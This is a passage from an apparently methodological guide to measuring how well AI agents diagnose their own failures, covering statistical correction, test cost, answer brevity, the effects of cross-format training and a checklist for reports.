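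Testers who compare many models or causes will find some differences by chance. Chandrahas reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine models and corrected for all 36 possible comparisons. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant, even though the test had 14,042 questions. A study that reports a separate format gap for each of eight causes, with 25 failures per cause, needs the same correction and has far less data.

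### Cost, terse answers and training

The full design is expensive. If two models each diagnose 200 of their own failures and 200 of the other's, in four versions, the test needs 3,200 calls, and 2,400 of those include a whole trace. A tester can avoid many of these calls. If the version without the trace shows only a fixed list, a few dozen calls with shuffled labels will show which causes the model picks most often. The tester can limit the version that removes the true cause to failures the model diagnosed correctly with the full list. The second model is needed only if the claim is about self-knowledge. A tester who only wants to know how often an agent can explain its failures unaided could run just the open version and spend the money saved on careful grading.

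Open scores may also be low because models answer too briefly. A model that writes "tool error" may be able to give the exact cause if asked for more detail. The tester can check this by sending the same follow-up, such as "Please be more specific", after every reply, right or wrong, and grading the answers before and after. The follow-up must not mention any cause. If the open score rises from 28% to 45%, brevity explains about half of the 33-point gap.

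Short answers are unlikely to explain the gap everywhere. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote exam questions as multiple choice, true or false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. GLM4-9B, a small open model, scored 47.7% on multiple choice, 26.6% on open questions and 24.8% on fill-in-the-blank. A blank needs only a word or phrase, so answering briefly should not have lowered that last score.

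The same study raises a harder problem, which is that training can change the gap. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GLM4-9B on different mixtures of formats and tested it on new questions. The second and third rows used the same amount of training material, and the last used about twice as much:

| Training | Multiple choice | Open | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.69% | 26.60% | 21.09 |
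| Multiple choice only | 53.20% | 26.57% | 26.63 |
| 30% of questions in all formats | 51.56% | 30.66% | 20.90 |
| All questions in all formats | 52.65% | 34.21% | 18.44 |

Training on multiple choice alone raised the closed score but not the open one, so the gap between them widened. Training on every format raised the open score more than the closed one, which narrowed the gap. On a separate benchmark, however, this training raised the open score by only 1.2 points, from 23.4% to 24.6%, so some of the larger gain may have come from familiarity with the kind of question in the training set.

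A developer could train a model on the eight causes in every format until it writes "corrupted tool data" without being shown the labels. The gap between its scores with and without labels might then almost vanish because the model had memorised the list, but it would be no better at explaining a ninth kind of failure. To detect this, a tester needs some failures whose causes are absent from the taxonomies used in training. The gap can also be small because a model diagnoses almost nothing in either format, so a report should always give both scores alongside the gap.

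### What a report should state

A reader who wants to judge a self-diagnosis score needs to find the following in the report:

- The claim, including whether the agent will have a list of causes when it is in use.
- Where the failures came from, how the testers know the causes, and what share of those causes people could find in the traces.
- The number of failures, the number of tasks they came from, and the number of successful attempts.
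- Whose failures the model diagnosed. If they were its own, the report should give a second model's scores on the same traces or make no claim about self-knowledge.
- The score for each version of the question, with the evidence-free baseline next to the closed score, and the rate of false alarms on successful attempts.
- The four counts for each pair of formats: right in both, right only in the closed version, right only in the open version, and wrong in both. The gap and its interval follow from these, with an allowance for failures that share a task.
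- The full prompts as the model received them, with the rule for ordering the labels. Rosenthal and colleagues recommend reporting the symbols and punctuation around the options as well.
- The grading rules, and the grader's error rates on a sample that people checked.
- Any known training on the same taxonomy.
- Which of these choices the testers made before they saw the results.

The most useful attachment is a table with one row per answer, listing the failure, task, question version, reply and grade. Other researchers can then recalculate the gap with a different guessing rate or a stricter grader without rerunning the agent.
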